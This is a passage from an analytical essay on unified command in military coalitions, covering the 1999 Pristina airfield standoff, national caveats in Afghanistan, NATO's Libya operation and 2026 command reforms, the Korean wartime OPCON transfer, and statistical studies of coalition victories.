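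Russia, Serbia's traditional ally, was angry at being left out of the peacekeeping plans. On 11 June about 300 Russian soldiers set off from Bosnia for the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital. KFOR might have arrived first, but it had delayed its advance by 24 hours because several contingents, above all the American one, were not ready. In *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, Fox (1999) used conversations with members of Jackson's staff to reconstruct what happened next.

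Clark ordered Jackson to fly in British and French airborne troops and take the airfield before the Russians did. British paratroopers waited beside helicopters with their engines running. FlightGlobal reported at the time that Gurkhas were also on standby and that Yugoslav fighter aircraft were still at the airfield. The helicopters never left, and according to Fox, the French, the Americans and finally the British each played a "red card", a national veto on the use of their troops.

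A red card is a contingent's power to stay out of an operation. Each state names an officer, usually the most senior one present, who can tell the coalition commander that his country cannot or will not take part. This goes further than the right of appeal that General Anderson had in 1942, because the officer can refuse at once if his instructions from home already cover the case. One of Jackson's staff told Fox that "the air was thick with" red cards during the move into Kosovo.

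The Russians reached the airfield first. When Jackson arrived on the evening of 12 June, they kept him out of the terminal and revved their vehicles through his press briefing on the runway. Clark wanted KFOR to block the runways, presumably to stop Russia from flying in more troops. According to Forces News' *Former British Army chief General Sir Mike Jackson dies aged 80*, Jackson thought this too risky and told Clark that he would not start a third world war for him.

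The press in 1999 presented this remark as Jackson's response to the earlier order. The Independent's *General Jackson refused orders*, for example, describes him refusing to seize the airport before the Russians came. He was more likely responding to the later order, since in the version of the conversation that King reproduces, Clark answers that he is only asking Jackson to block the runways.

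Both generals then appealed to their governments, and only Jackson got support. Clark also asked Ellis for American helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed it with his British counterpart, Sir Charles Guthrie, and they decided not to back Clark's plan.

In King's version, Jackson also says that Clark has no authority to give such an order, and Clark replies that he has it as SACEUR and that NATO's secretary-general supports him. Fox sides with Jackson. A commander in Jackson's position had only operational control (OPCON) of the national contingents, for a mission their governments had approved through the Council, and confronting Russian troops was a different mission. This explains why Jackson could not have sent the French to the airfield against their government's wishes. It justifies his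 own refusal less well, since securing the main airfield was arguably part of occupying Kosovo, and Clark, his superior, thought it was.

That September Shelton told a Senate committee that Jackson's conduct was "troubling", but said little about his own part in the decision. The committee's chairman, John Warner, complained that second-guessing at every level destroyed unity of command. He suggested that the United States might in future have to insist on American officers in all of NATO's key posts. This probably would not have helped Clark, because Ellis, an American officer, had also consulted his superiors at home.

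As at Strasbourg in 1945, the supreme commander could not carry out an order that the governments supplying the troops opposed. Little harm resulted. Adrian Freer, a British paratroop commander, spent a "weird" 24 hours alongside the Russians at the airfield. He said 25 years later, in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls World War Three Moment in Kosovo*, that a disaster had been averted. Clark described the affair as an ordinary policy disagreement that should have stayed out of the newspapers.

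### Two wars in Afghanistan

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan with a small coalition to overthrow the Taliban government and hunt Al-Qaeda. The commanders of this operation, Enduring Freedom, answered to US Central Command. At the end of 2001 an international conference in Bonn agreed on a second force under a UN mandate, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), to keep order around Kabul. NATO took over ISAF in 2003, so its commander then answered to SACEUR. ISAF expanded across the country in stages in 2005 and 2006.

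Officially, the American-led operation handled counter-terrorism and trained the Afghan army, while ISAF did peacekeeping and, later, counter-insurgency. But troops under the two chains of command were soon often doing much the same work, and the United States and SACEUR had no common superior who could make one force help the other. From October 2008 the American general who led ISAF also commanded most of the US forces in Afghanistan, but he still reported to two sets of superiors.

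Having two operations in Afghanistan suited some governments because they could choose how much fighting to take on. From 2003 to 2007, France kept its regular battalion under ISAF in Kabul, where there was little fighting, while a small force of French commandos fought under the American operation near the Pakistani border. German mandates largely ruled out taking part in the American operation.

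Each contingent also had a chain of command to its own capital. In 2004 the Canadian general Rick Hillier commanded ISAF, but its Canadian troops answered to a Canadian colonel. The colonel often refused him, and to overrule the colonel, Hillier had to telephone Ottawa. He called the Canadian battalion the "CAN'T BAT", a pun on the NATO abbreviation CANBAT, and began using other countries' troops instead.

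### What the caveats forbade

The colonel was following Canada's national caveats. Saideman and Auerswald's 2012 article *Comparing Caveats* describes a wide range of such restrictions.

| Kind of caveat | Example from Afghanistan |
|---|---|
| Place | German troops stayed in the north unless the defence minister let them move temporarily |
| Type of operation | Until 2009 Germany ruled out offensive operations |
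| Use of force | Germany's note to NATO's rules of engagement banned lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent |
| Permission from home | In 2004 the Canadian commander in Kabul needed approval for any operation of higher than usual risk |
| Numbers and equipment | German mandates capped the number of troops, and some weapons systems needed a mandate of their own |

National restrictions on where troops could go affected operations in Afghanistan in small ways every week. NATO attached teams of 30 to 40 soldiers to Afghan battalions to train them and to call in artillery and aircraft. When a battalion with German mentors went south to fight, its mentors stayed behind. French mentors could go after calling Paris for permission, but several Canadian officers said one team arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation in 2008 because it had to wait for approval.

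States usually told NATO about their written caveats but were less open about unwritten ones, which a commander might discover only when he gave an order. Officers also applied "soft" caveats, avoiding a task because they expected it to cause trouble in their parliament. More than one senior commander called the unstated restrictions "insidious".

Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known caveats at 50 to 80. They took their figures from General James Jones, then SACEUR, in October 2006 and from General Karl-Heinz Lather, chief of staff at NATO's European headquarters, in June 2008. The count is a poor measure of how tightly restricted the force was, because one rule that kept more than 4,000 Germans in the north mattered more than many minor ones. *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) points out that scholars do not agree on what counts as a caveat.

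### Why some contingents had more freedom

Saideman and Auerswald studied why some governments restricted their troops more than others. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, compared Canada, France and Germany in detail up to 2009, and classified the 16 contingents that had at least 500 soldiers at the end of that year.

They argue that a country's caveats depend first on who decides to send its troops. In a coalition government, several parties must agree, and the least willing can ask for conditions in return. These conditions become caveats, which are hard to lift because all the parties must agree again. A president, or a prime minister with a majority, can decide alone, so the caveats then depend on whether that leader cares more about what the troops achieve or about how they behave.

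| Government | Tight caveats | Medium | Medium, later loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | None | Denmark |
| Presidential, single-party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

In Germany, parliament had to approve every deployment and renew it each year. The defence ministry wanted broad majorities, so it wrote mandates that cautious members could accept. In 2009, after fighting had spread to northern Afghanistan, the minister eased the rules on offensive operations. Members of the parliamentary defence committee apparently learned of the change only in July and were surprised.

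In France the president decided what forces to commit to Afghanistan. Jacques Chirac had fallen out with the American government over Iraq and kept the French commitment small and quiet. Nicolas Sarkozy, who replaced him in May 2007, wanted France to rejoin NATO's integrated command and thought it would need to do more in Afghanistan to have influence within that command. In 2008 he sent a battalion to Kapisa, a much more dangerous area east of Kabul, where it served under American command.

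Canada had a minority government from 2004, which might have had to bargain like a coalition, but the opposition parties could not unite. Civilians left the rules almost entirely to the chief of the defence staff, who until 2005 was Ray Henault. Canadian soldiers in Somalia had beaten a prisoner to death in 1993, and the scandal had ended several senior careers, so Henault and his deputy tried to avoid risk by controlling what their soldiers did. Commanders could wait 24 hours or more for an answer from Ottawa. Henault's successor, Hillier, had hated serving under tight rules in the Balkans, as had his staff, and he gave commanders wide freedom. Brigadier General David Fraser, who in 2006 led Canadian troops in their heaviest fighting since the Korean War, said that he only had to notify Ottawa of what he was doing.

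Saideman and Auerswald also tested whether terrorist attacks, public opinion or national culture explained the caveats. Terrorists killed 191 people in Spain in 2004, yet Spanish caveats were tight. Poland had suffered no such attack, and its caveats were loose. Only 21 per cent of Poles supported the mission on average between 2006 and 2008, compared with 38 per cent of Germans. Countries with high public support did tend to have fewer caveats, but caveats varied widely among countries where the mission was unpopular. National culture cannot explain why Canada's caveats changed within a year or so.

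The argument about coalitions is persuasive, although the table lists Turkey as a coalition government when it had one only until 2002, before the main period of the study. With Turkey reclassified, six of the seven remaining coalition governments still had tight or medium caveats, compared with four of the other nine governments. The second half of the theory, that whether a president imposes caveats depends on his outlook, is harder to test because the evidence for each leader's outlook comes largely from interviews held after the decisions. *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman 2014) later drew on more than 250 interviews and reached the same main conclusion.

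### Would they have come without caveats?

Commanders complained bitterly about caveats. General John Craddock, a later SACEUR, said that they increased the risk to every soldier in Afghanistan. ISAF was small for such a large country, so when one contingent could not move, another had to fill the gap, usually in the south and east, where the fighting was worst. The contingents that filled these gaps took more casualties and called some of the others "rations-consumers". Saideman and Auerswald believe that troop shortages and caveats together gave the insurgents breathing space and forced the Americans to nearly double their force in 2009.

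Defenders of caveats reply that some of these troops would otherwise have stayed at home. NATO's planners evidently agreed, because they wrote the early plans broadly enough for states to opt out of particular missions. In 2010 the Dutch government fell when its parties could not agree whether to keep troops in Afghanistan. Even soldiers tied to one place can be useful. When the French battalion went to Kapisa, some American units could leave for the south, and without the Germans, other troops would have had to hold the north.

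Germany may have needed caveats to send troops to Afghanistan, since a mandate without restrictions might well have failed in parliament. Canada and France did not need them to take part. Both lifted most of their restrictions when one leader replaced another, and neither withdrew as a result. Canada's parliament did later insist on an end date of 2011, but that limited how long the troops could fight rather than how they could fight.

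The reply also does not justify keeping national restrictions secret. A commander can plan around a restriction, such as the German refusal to leave northern Afghanistan, only if he knows about it before the operation begins.

In October 2009 Saideman (2009) argued that the caveats reflected deep differences among NATO's members over the use of force. He thought the members were unlikely to agree soon on another operation outside their own territory.

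### Libya: half the alliance

In March 2011 Libyan forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi were close to retaking Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against him, and the UN Security Council authorized the use of force to protect civilians. An American-led coalition began bombing on 19 March. NATO took command on 31 March and, according to NATO (2012), ended the operation on 31 October.

NATO had 28 members at the time, and all had to consent to the decision, but only half took part. Surf Wiki lists 18 participating states, which were 14 NATO members plus Jordan, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of the members attacked targets on the ground. AIN (2011) reports strike missions by Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Italy and Norway, and the other three were Britain, France and the United States. Qatar and the Emirates also flew strikes, while Swedish aircraft flew only reconnaissance and air defence.

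Lieutenant General Charles Bouchard of Canada commanded the operation from Naples. His air headquarters in Italy grew from about 100 people to nearly 400, and his aircraft flew more than 26,000 sorties. More than 9,600 of these were strike missions, though the crews on many of them dropped nothing.

The governments most reluctant to fight in Libya sent no forces, so Bouchard, unlike ISAF's commanders, did not have to find safe work for reluctant contingents. Germany stayed out, and so did Poland, whose troops had been among the least restricted in Afghanistan. A government could let the others use NATO's headquarters without joining the war. This let willing members act through the alliance, but it left the fighting to a small group. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO’s Lessons From Libya*, the operation exposed shortages of resources and poor preparation for a new war, and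 its air commander did not want it to be the template for the next one.

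## 2014 to 2026: who commands in NATO and in Korea

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO's headquarters were organized for operations like those in Afghanistan and Libya. A reform completed in 2012 had given two joint force commands, at Brunssum in the Netherlands and Naples in Italy, the task of running operations abroad, and had closed the air, land and naval headquarters under them. Ruiz Palmer and Simón (2026) argue in *Rebalancing NATO's Command*, a study for the Brussels research centre CSDS, that this left the joint commands unable to run a large campaign in Europe. The remaining air, land and maritime headquarters reported directly to SACEUR, who in a major war might have had to direct several regional battles himself while also managing the danger of nuclear escalation.

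### Back to defending territory

The members rebuilt the command in stages. They created a headquarters at Ulm in Germany to move and supply troops across Europe, and in 2019 they activated a third joint force command at Norfolk, Virginia, for the North Atlantic and the Arctic. At Vilnius in 2023 they approved regional plans under which each joint command would lead the fighting in its own part of the alliance's territory. SACEUR would set the overall strategy and direct the air, land and naval headquarters to support whichever region needed them most. He has nine main subordinate headquarters, up from four during the Cold War.

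The governments also agreed on a target for forces at high readiness, reportedly 100 brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft, and 250 surface warships and attack submarines. But SACEUR does not command these forces from day to day. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that most of them stay under national command until their governments transfer them.

### What SACEUR can order before the Council decides

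SACEUR has the most freedom in air defence, which he has directed in peacetime since 1961. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland overnight, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. The North Atlantic Council discussed the incursion later that day. The pilots did not have to wait for the Council because the allies had pre-delegated authority, which allowed action under stated conditions without a new political decision.

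Without a Council decision, SACEUR can do little more with ground forces than prepare them. In 2015 the defence ministers allowed him to put NATO's rapid reaction troops on alert, assemble them and get them ready to travel, but the Council still had to order the deployment. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council activated NATO's defence plans, which gave SACEUR more freedom to move forces that governments had made available. The next day allied leaders announced that parts of the reaction force would deploy.

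The 2023 regional plans should shorten this process, because governments have already discussed which forces would defend which areas. But the Council would still have to activate a plan, and each state would still have to release its units.

The detailed rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far SACEUR could go in the first hours of an attack. He could not begin a ground campaign with troops that were still under national command. A state under attack could defend itself at once under its own generals, and its neighbours might fight beside it for some time before they all came under one commander. The US president could also send American forces into action through SACEUR's other post, as head of the US European Command.

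### The posts change hands

In February 2026 the allies agreed to place all three joint force commands under Europeans. The table compares the new arrangement, as ICDS describes it, with the one Ruiz Palmer and Simón recorded a month earlier.

| Post or headquarters | Task | Led in January 2026 by | Led under the February agreement by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACEUR | Overall strategy | United States | United States |
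| Joint Force Command Norfolk | North Atlantic and Arctic | United States | Britain |
| Joint Force Command Naples | Mediterranean and Black Sea | United States | Italy |
| Joint Force Command Brunssum | Baltic and central Europe | A European ally | Germany and Poland in turn |
| Air command | Air operations across the whole area | United States | United States |
| Land command | Land forces across the whole area | United States | United States |
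| Maritime command | Naval operations across the whole area | A European ally | United States |

The United States gave up two regional commands and gained the maritime command. On 24 September 2026, the British general Nick Perry succeeded the American vice admiral Doug Perry, who had led NATO's Norfolk headquarters since January 2024. Nick Perry is the first British officer to command it, according to NATO (2026).

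### Does a post bring power?

A European general in Naples is now responsible for defending a large region but depends on the United States for much of what that would require. Ruiz Palmer and Simón list intelligence and surveillance, missile defence, long-range strikes, transport and advanced communications among the areas where NATO relies too heavily on American forces. They warn that if Europeans take over commands before they have matching forces, the result will be "hollow leadership".

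If the European commanders at Naples and Brunssum both request surveillance aircraft at the same time, one for the Black Sea and the other for the Baltic, SACEUR decides which request comes first. The aircraft probably belong to the United States, and an American general runs the air command. The two European commanders can explain their needs, but Americans still make the important decisions.

This was already partly true when Americans led Naples and Norfolk, since they too had to ask SACEUR for aircraft. But their own armed forces owned most of the equipment, and they presumably found it easier to get information from American agencies. ICDS asks whether the European-led commands have enough staff, authority and access to capabilities to do their job. They need staff, for example, to turn intelligence into targets and orders.

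The new posts still give Europeans some power. The joint commanders help shape the regional plans, and in a war they would decide how to use the forces SACEUR assigned to them. But SACEUR would decide how to move reserves between regions, and decisions of that kind gave Foch much of his influence in 1918. The February agreement therefore probably gives Europeans more influence over how NATO would fight in each region than over which region gets reserves first.

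### Reform in stages

Ruiz Palmer and Simón wanted Europeans to take over the commands gradually, as their forces improved. They proposed four steps, with the first three before 2030:

1. *Merge European headquarters.* France, Germany and Poland would each lead a multinational army headquarters able to command up to three corps. One could be ready within 72 hours, another within 10 days and the last within 30. The allies would also combine their separate air and naval headquarters into three air strike forces and two fleets.
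2. *Move Norfolk to Britain.* A European would command it, possibly by 2027, and would be closer to the Nordic countries it helps to defend.
3. *Hand over Naples.* Europeans would then lead all three joint commands. American deputies could arrange support from US forces.
4. *Consider handing over the air, land and maritime commands.* This would happen after 2030, and only if the new European headquarters had proved that they could do the work.

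By the study's standard, the allied governments moved too early. They agreed to hand over the commands in Norfolk and Naples only a month after the study appeared, long before anyone could have built the European headquarters that it set as the first step. Perry's command also remains in Virginia.

But there is a good case for not waiting until European forces are fully ready. Ruiz Palmer and Simón themselves point out that waiting would give governments less reason to merge those forces. It would also leave NATO badly prepared if the United States chose to do less in a war. It is easier to demand more staff and better intelligence for a headquarters that a European already leads. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, because EU countries have increased defence spending by more than 70 per cent since 2021, according to ICDS, though they could still spend the money on more national headquarters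 rather than shared ones.

ICDS also proposes adapting the command in stages and discusses a problem with regional commands. States can defend themselves more cheaply and effectively by concentrating on the nearest threat, but each ally has also promised to help the others wherever they need it. A Polish commander at Brunssum might reasonably resist sending troops to the Mediterranean while Russian forces stood near the Polish border. SACEUR could overrule him, but Poland's government could still refuse to let Polish units leave.

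Ruiz Palmer and Simón want SACEUR to remain an American because the post connects NATO's conventional defence with American nuclear weapons and reinforcements. They also worry about an "empty-shell SACEUR", who would keep his formal authority while the United States took little part in the fighting. European soldiers would then die under a general whose government had few troops at risk. The allies had a similar quarrel over Bosnia.

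### The planned force for Ukraine

Britain and France are preparing to lead the Multinational Force Ukraine, a force outside NATO that has a commander and a headquarters but would deploy only after the fighting ends and at Kyiv's request. In the *Declaration of intent* (UK government, 2026), Britain, France and Ukraine agreed on 6 January that the force's joint staff would control all its movements and operations but would have to coordinate them with the Ukrainian General Staff. The British lieutenant general Tom Bateman took command in Paris on 24 July in a planned rotation, with a French deputy, according to the UK government's *UK takes command of multinational force for Ukraine*. The Week's *'Coalition of the willing' to hold first military exercise* reports that 24 nations, not including the United States, have made military commitments. In Poland in November, about 2,800 troops from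 11 countries rehearsed the deployment, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Coalition of the Willing kicks off first exercise for post-war Ukraine deployment*.

The governments have publicly agreed that Bateman would command the force, but have not published how much authority he would have over each contingent. British ministers refused to give details, citing operational security, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK and France to lead new multinational force for Ukraine*. In *Europe Is Preparing to Enter Ukraine*, a personal newsletter post, Boserup imagines a Russian missile hitting a training base and asks whether the commander could strike the launch site or would first have to call London and Paris. The declaration does not settle this. It allows the force to defend itself and carry out its mission, but leaves the partners' obligations to one another to an agreement they had yet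 to negotiate. They may have made secret arrangements.

### Korea: one commander for two governments

On 14 July 1950, less than three weeks after North Korea invaded, President Syngman Rhee of South Korea placed all his armed forces under General MacArthur, the American who commanded the United Nations troops. The transfer was to last as long as the hostilities. Rhee handed over far more authority than Britain or France had given Foch, but his army was close to collapse and he had few alternatives.

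Rhee could still defy the UN commander. In June 1953 he opposed the armistice that the Americans were negotiating, and Korean guards obeyed his order to release more than 25,000 prisoners of war without UN Command's consent. He then reluctantly accepted the armistice in return for American promises that included a defence treaty and economic aid. After the fighting stopped, South Korea agreed to leave its forces under UN Command's operational control (OPCON) for as long as that command was responsible for the country's defence.

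In November 1978 the two allies moved this authority to a new Combined Forces Command. An American four-star general leads it with a Korean four-star deputy and a mixed staff. Both governments give him strategic guidance through a committee of their senior officers, so neither can direct the command alone. He answers to only two governments, while NATO's commander answers to a council of 32 members, but if the two disagree, no majority or third party can settle the matter.

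During a military coup on 12 December 1979, South Korean generals brought part of a division into Seoul without the agreement of the new command's American commander, John Wickham, who had operational control of it. In May 1980 the Korean military took back other units from the combined command, and some of them helped to crush an uprising in Gwangju. Many Koreans blamed the United States for not preventing this. Wickham had authority to defend the country against North Korea, but this gave him little power over Korean officers who chose to obey their Korean superiors.

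South Korea regained peacetime control of its forces in 1994. In a war, the American general would still command the forces that both countries assign to the combined command.

### The handover that keeps moving

South Korea has been trying to take over the wartime command for almost twenty years. The table shows how the plan has changed.

| Year | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | The allies plan to abolish the combined command and hand over wartime control in April 2012. A US command in Korea would support a separate Korean one. |
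| 2010 | They postpone the handover to December 2015, after the sinking of a South Korean warship that an international investigation blamed on North Korea. |
| 2014 | They replace the date with conditions. |
| 2018 | They decide to keep the combined command, with a Korean general in charge and an American deputy. |
| 2019 | South Korea completes the first of three tests of its ability to lead. |
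| 2025 | The defence ministers agree to seek certification of the second test in 2026. |
| 2026 | The allies carry out the second assessment but announce no certification. |

*미 전쟁부, 전작권 전환에 "합의된 조건 충족이 우선"*, by 조 for Voice of America's Korean service, lists three conditions for the handover. South Korea must have the military capabilities to lead the combined defence, the alliance must be able to respond to North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation in Korea and the surrounding region must allow a stable handover. After the third test, the two presidents would decide when the handover takes place.

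South Korea can buy weapons and train staff officers to meet the first condition. It has much less control over the other two, because North Korea can make both harder to meet by building more missiles. In October 2026 General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, said that "conditions have changed" and that there were "new standards" to uphold, according to The Korea Times' *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, US hold talks on OPCON transfer, alliance* (2026). Korean officials say they have met the requirements of the second test, but the Americans disagree.

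President Lee Jae Myung wants to complete the transfer before his term ends in 2030. On 29 November he argued that South Korea had one of the world's five strongest militaries and spent about one and a half times North Korea's entire national income on defence. Lee and his supporters also see having a Korean lead Korea's defence as a matter of sovereignty.

The American military has a serious practical objection to a Korean wartime commander. Green writes in *Wartime Opcon debate heats up* that 95 per cent of South Korea's strategic intelligence comes from the United States. He adds that Brunson's command worries about Korean shortages in cyber and AI capabilities, and about China or Russia joining a war. A Korean commander might receive a warning too late, or without enough detail to act on it. But this does not show that the commander has to be American, because the United States could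 give a Korean general the same intelligence through his American deputy, if it were willing to share it as freely.

### The talks in late 2026

Lee's government had hoped to announce a target year for the transfer at the two defence ministers' annual meeting in the autumn. On 28 October the allies postponed the meeting to early 2027, the first time since 1998 that it had slipped past the end of the year. They also promised a "timely" transfer, where earlier statements had promised to "expedite" it. Seoul denied that the change in wording meant a delay, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026). Work (2025), in *The Variables of OPCON*, found that the allies' earlier promises of faster progress had been followed by repeated delays.

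American officials told a Korean parliamentary delegation visiting in early November that they had postponed the meeting because of scheduling, not because of a disagreement (Kim, 2026, *Defense committee chair says OPCON agreement stands despite US midterm outcome*). Scheduling may well have played a part, but the allies did disagree. They had finished the assessment for the second test during their summer exercise, but had set no date for completing the certification and no target year for the transfer (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*).

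On 1 December an American defence official repeated that the allies had to meet the conditions before any transfer, and gave no date. The next day The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) reported that the two sides were exchanging early views on returning to the 2007 idea, under which South Korea and the United States would each have their own command. Formal discussions had not begun.

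Parallel commands would remove one American worry, that US forces in Korea would serve under an allied general, and would let Lee say that Koreans led their own defence. American divisions have fought under allied generals before, but no Korean general has led the alliance's forces in Korea, and some observers think Washington is uncomfortable with the idea.

Separate commands could do serious harm in a war. If the Korean commander wanted American aircraft to attack artillery near Seoul and the American commander wanted them to attack missile sites farther north, neither could give the other an order. They would have to settle the dispute between themselves or refer it to their governments, much as Haig and Pétain did before Foch's appointment.

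The existing plan keeps a single commander, which is a strong reason to prefer it, but it works only if Washington will let a Korean general direct American forces. If Washington would take those forces back in a crisis, the allies would be better off knowing now, while they can still practise working through two headquarters. Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul plans to discuss the transfer in Washington later in December with his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, and the two governments hope to reach a final decision at the postponed meeting early in 2027.

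## Do coalitions with one commander fight better? Statistical studies

The case against parallel commands in Korea relies mainly on famous examples, such as Haig and Pétain in early 1918. Other examples might support the opposite conclusion, so some political scientists have compared many coalitions over a century or more. Few of them have focused on command, and their evidence is limited.

### Counting wars

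The most detailed figures come from *Successful Military Coalitions* (Morey 2018), a conference draft. Morey used the Correlates of War, a standard academic list of wars between states since 1816. He counted each side in a war once, however many states fought on it, so that a victory by three allies would not count as three victories. He also split the largest wars into separate theatres or phases, which gave him 188 observations.

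Morey counted states on the same side as a coalition only if they had made a joint military plan. By that test, the Arab states that fought Israel in 1967 were fighting in parallel rather than as a coalition. He listed 30 coalitions and sorted them by how much control of their troops the members had given up.

| Command | Who directs the troops | Coalitions | Chance of winning, other factors held constant | Chance of winning, command only |
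|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | Each state alone | None | 21% | 42% |
| Independent | National commanders, following a joint plan | 3 | 33% | 52% |
| Joint | A committee, or two or more commanders of similar standing | 10 | 49% | 62% |
| Unified | One commander | 17 | 63% | 71% |

The fourth column gives Morey's own predictions. His model accounts for which side started the war, the balance of national power, and the number of states and democracies on each side. In this model, each step down the table roughly doubles the odds of victory (the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning), though the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 3.3. The last column comes from a simpler model that uses only the type of command.

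Morey estimates that out of 100 otherwise similar wars, a coalition with one commander would win about 63 and a coalition run by a committee about 49. But a gap that large would appear by chance almost half the time (p ≈ 0.45) if the two kinds of command were equally good, so it may not be real. His evidence that unified coalitions do better than sides with no coalition is much stronger (p ≈ 0.01), but that comparison does little to help states that have already decided to fight together choose a form of command.

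The test may be too strict, because it seems to treat the two predictions as if they came from unrelated samples. Even a better test of the same model would not settle the matter. The model assumes that each step down the table improves the odds by the same factor, and most of the 188 observations are sides without a coalition, so the estimated difference between a committee and a single commander depends partly on how states fighting alone did. When Morey estimated each type separately instead, unified commands kept a clear advantage, but the estimates became less precise.

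He also describes unified command as more than tripling a lone state's chance of victory. That holds in the fourth column, but in the simpler model the chance rises by only about 70 per cent. In the full model too, adding a partner in itself lowers the chance of victory. Each additional non-democratic state cancels about two thirds of the gain from one step towards unified command, but the benefit of an additional democracy outweighs the harm of adding a member.

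The published version, *Centralized command and coalition victory* (Morey 2020), reaches the same general conclusion, that the odds of victory rise as states surrender more control. The figures above are from the draft and may differ from the published ones.

### What counted as a unified command

Morey classified every coalition except one by the highest level of integration it reached. The Allies on the western front therefore count as unified for the whole of the First World War, although Foch directed their strategy only for about the last seven months. The exception is the German and Austrian coalition on the eastern front, which Morey classified as joint although it tried a single commander for less than a month.

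By his definition, a unified commander must be able to send orders to every coalition unit and have them carried out. Foch hardly met that standard, since Haig refused to continue an attack near Roye and faced no consequences. The Allies in the Pacific from 1941 to 1945 also count as unified, though they divided the ocean between MacArthur and a separate naval commander. The coalition in the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 is an example of command by committee in the draft's text, but a unified command in its list. The coalition may have changed from one to the other, but the draft doesn't make clear whether it did.

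These choices matter because the sample contains only 30 coalitions. Only three had independent commands: the Balkan states that defeated the Ottoman Empire in 1912 and 1913, and the Arab states that fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Nine of the 30 come from the two world wars. The Western Allies of the Second World War account for three of the 17 unified commands, one for each theatre, although largely the same governments and chiefs of staff oversaw all three. The most recent coalition fought in the Gulf War of 1991, so the figures do not cover NATO's operations or the national caveats that complicated them.

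### Counting battles

A battle can be a better test than a war, because a coalition may fight well and still lose the war for other reasons. In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (2022), Cappella Zielinski and Grauer examined 492 major battles fought from 1900 to 2003 in 62 wars between states. They found 228 cases in which forces from different political communities fought side by side. About 40 per cent of these included a non-state force, such as a rebel army.

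These coalitions won almost 54 per cent of their battles, compared with 45 per cent for armies fighting alone. Shared experience made a larger difference. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the others. "Recently" generally meant within the previous 25 years, including earlier in the same war. The gap of about 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it comes from simple win rates that were not adjusted for other factors.

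Neither comparison measures command. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer use the example of Britain and France in 1914 to connect experience to command. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, had told Sir John French, who led the British army in France, that he would never serve under an Allied general. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he commanded everybody. They argued for days over where the British would stand in the counter-offensive on the Marne, which gave the Germans more time to prepare. Sir John put himself under Joffre once the battle began and took back his independence afterwards.

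In October the two armies agreed to split command around Ypres, with Sir John commanding the British and Foch the French. Their troops were so mixed that, according to a senior British officer, neither commander could issue an order without the other's approval. The two armies still stopped the German attack. The paper concludes that partners learn by trial and error how much authority to share, and that forcing a single commander on a reluctant ally can backfire.

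The example is a good warning against treating unity of command as a rule, but it fits the paper's statistics badly. British and French troops had fought together against the Boxers only 14 years earlier, so by its measure they were already experienced partners when they quarrelled before the Marne. Separate commands worked at Ypres partly because Foch and the British were defending the same ground. They almost failed in March 1918, when Haig and Pétain each feared for a different part of the front.

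In an earlier article directly about command, *Organizing for performance* (2020), Cappella Zielinski and Grauer argue that no single structure suits every coalition, and that a good one makes efficient use of what each partner brings, whether large or small, and discourages partners from leaving the fighting to others. They report that 178 of 480 major battles involved a coalition. But they test the argument on British and French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second, so they give no general estimate to compare with Morey's.

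### Trust

States that trust each other may accept a foreign commander more easily. They may also share intelligence, keep their promises and stay in the war when it goes badly, all of which would help them win whoever was in command. The British and Americans had a common language and largely common aims in 1942, so their success under Eisenhower does not show how much the command contributed.

Morey argues that partners need to trust each other before they can integrate their forces, but his model has no measure of trust. The number of democracies is at best a rough substitute. Shared experience in battle comes closer, and it made a large difference in the battle data. But partners who fight together repeatedly belong to coalitions that survived earlier battles, perhaps because they were already good at fighting.

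Comparing the same partners at different times is useful because their languages and military traditions change slowly. In *War by coalition*, Grieco (2016) studied Britain and France in the First World War and again in the defeat of 1940, and statistically analyzed coalition wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Her main finding is that differences in how coalitions organized themselves account for differences in how well they fought, including within one coalition over the years.

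This is better evidence than a comparison between the Anglo-American alliance and the Arab states of 1948, but it still can't isolate the effect of a single commander. Grieco recommends joint planning, a single commander with an integrated staff, and a free exchange of information. A coalition that adopts all three at once may gain mostly from the exchange of information. Other conditions within a coalition can change at the same time, as when large numbers of American troops arrived in France in the same months that Foch was taking charge.

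### Crisis

Governments often agree to a single commander only when they are losing. This could make unified command look worse than it is, because a coalition already close to defeat may lose with or without a single commander.

There is also a bias in the other direction. A coalition has to survive long enough to reform its command, so one that collapses in the first weeks is recorded with whatever loose arrangement it had at the start. Morey makes this bias worse by using the highest level each coalition ever reached. The British and French armies count as a success for unified command because they held on until 1918, but they would have counted as a failure of separate commands if the Germans had won in 1914. His model includes nothing on how the war was going when the command changed, so nobody can say which bias is larger.

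In *How Friends Fight*, Mahoney (2023) recorded the command arrangements of coalitions by front, side and day for wars from 1900 to 2003, so the Allies of February 1918 can be separated from the Allies of May. This greatly reduces the timing problem but does not remove the effect of the crisis, which may also have led governments to send reserves or accept losses they had refused before.

### A dominant partner

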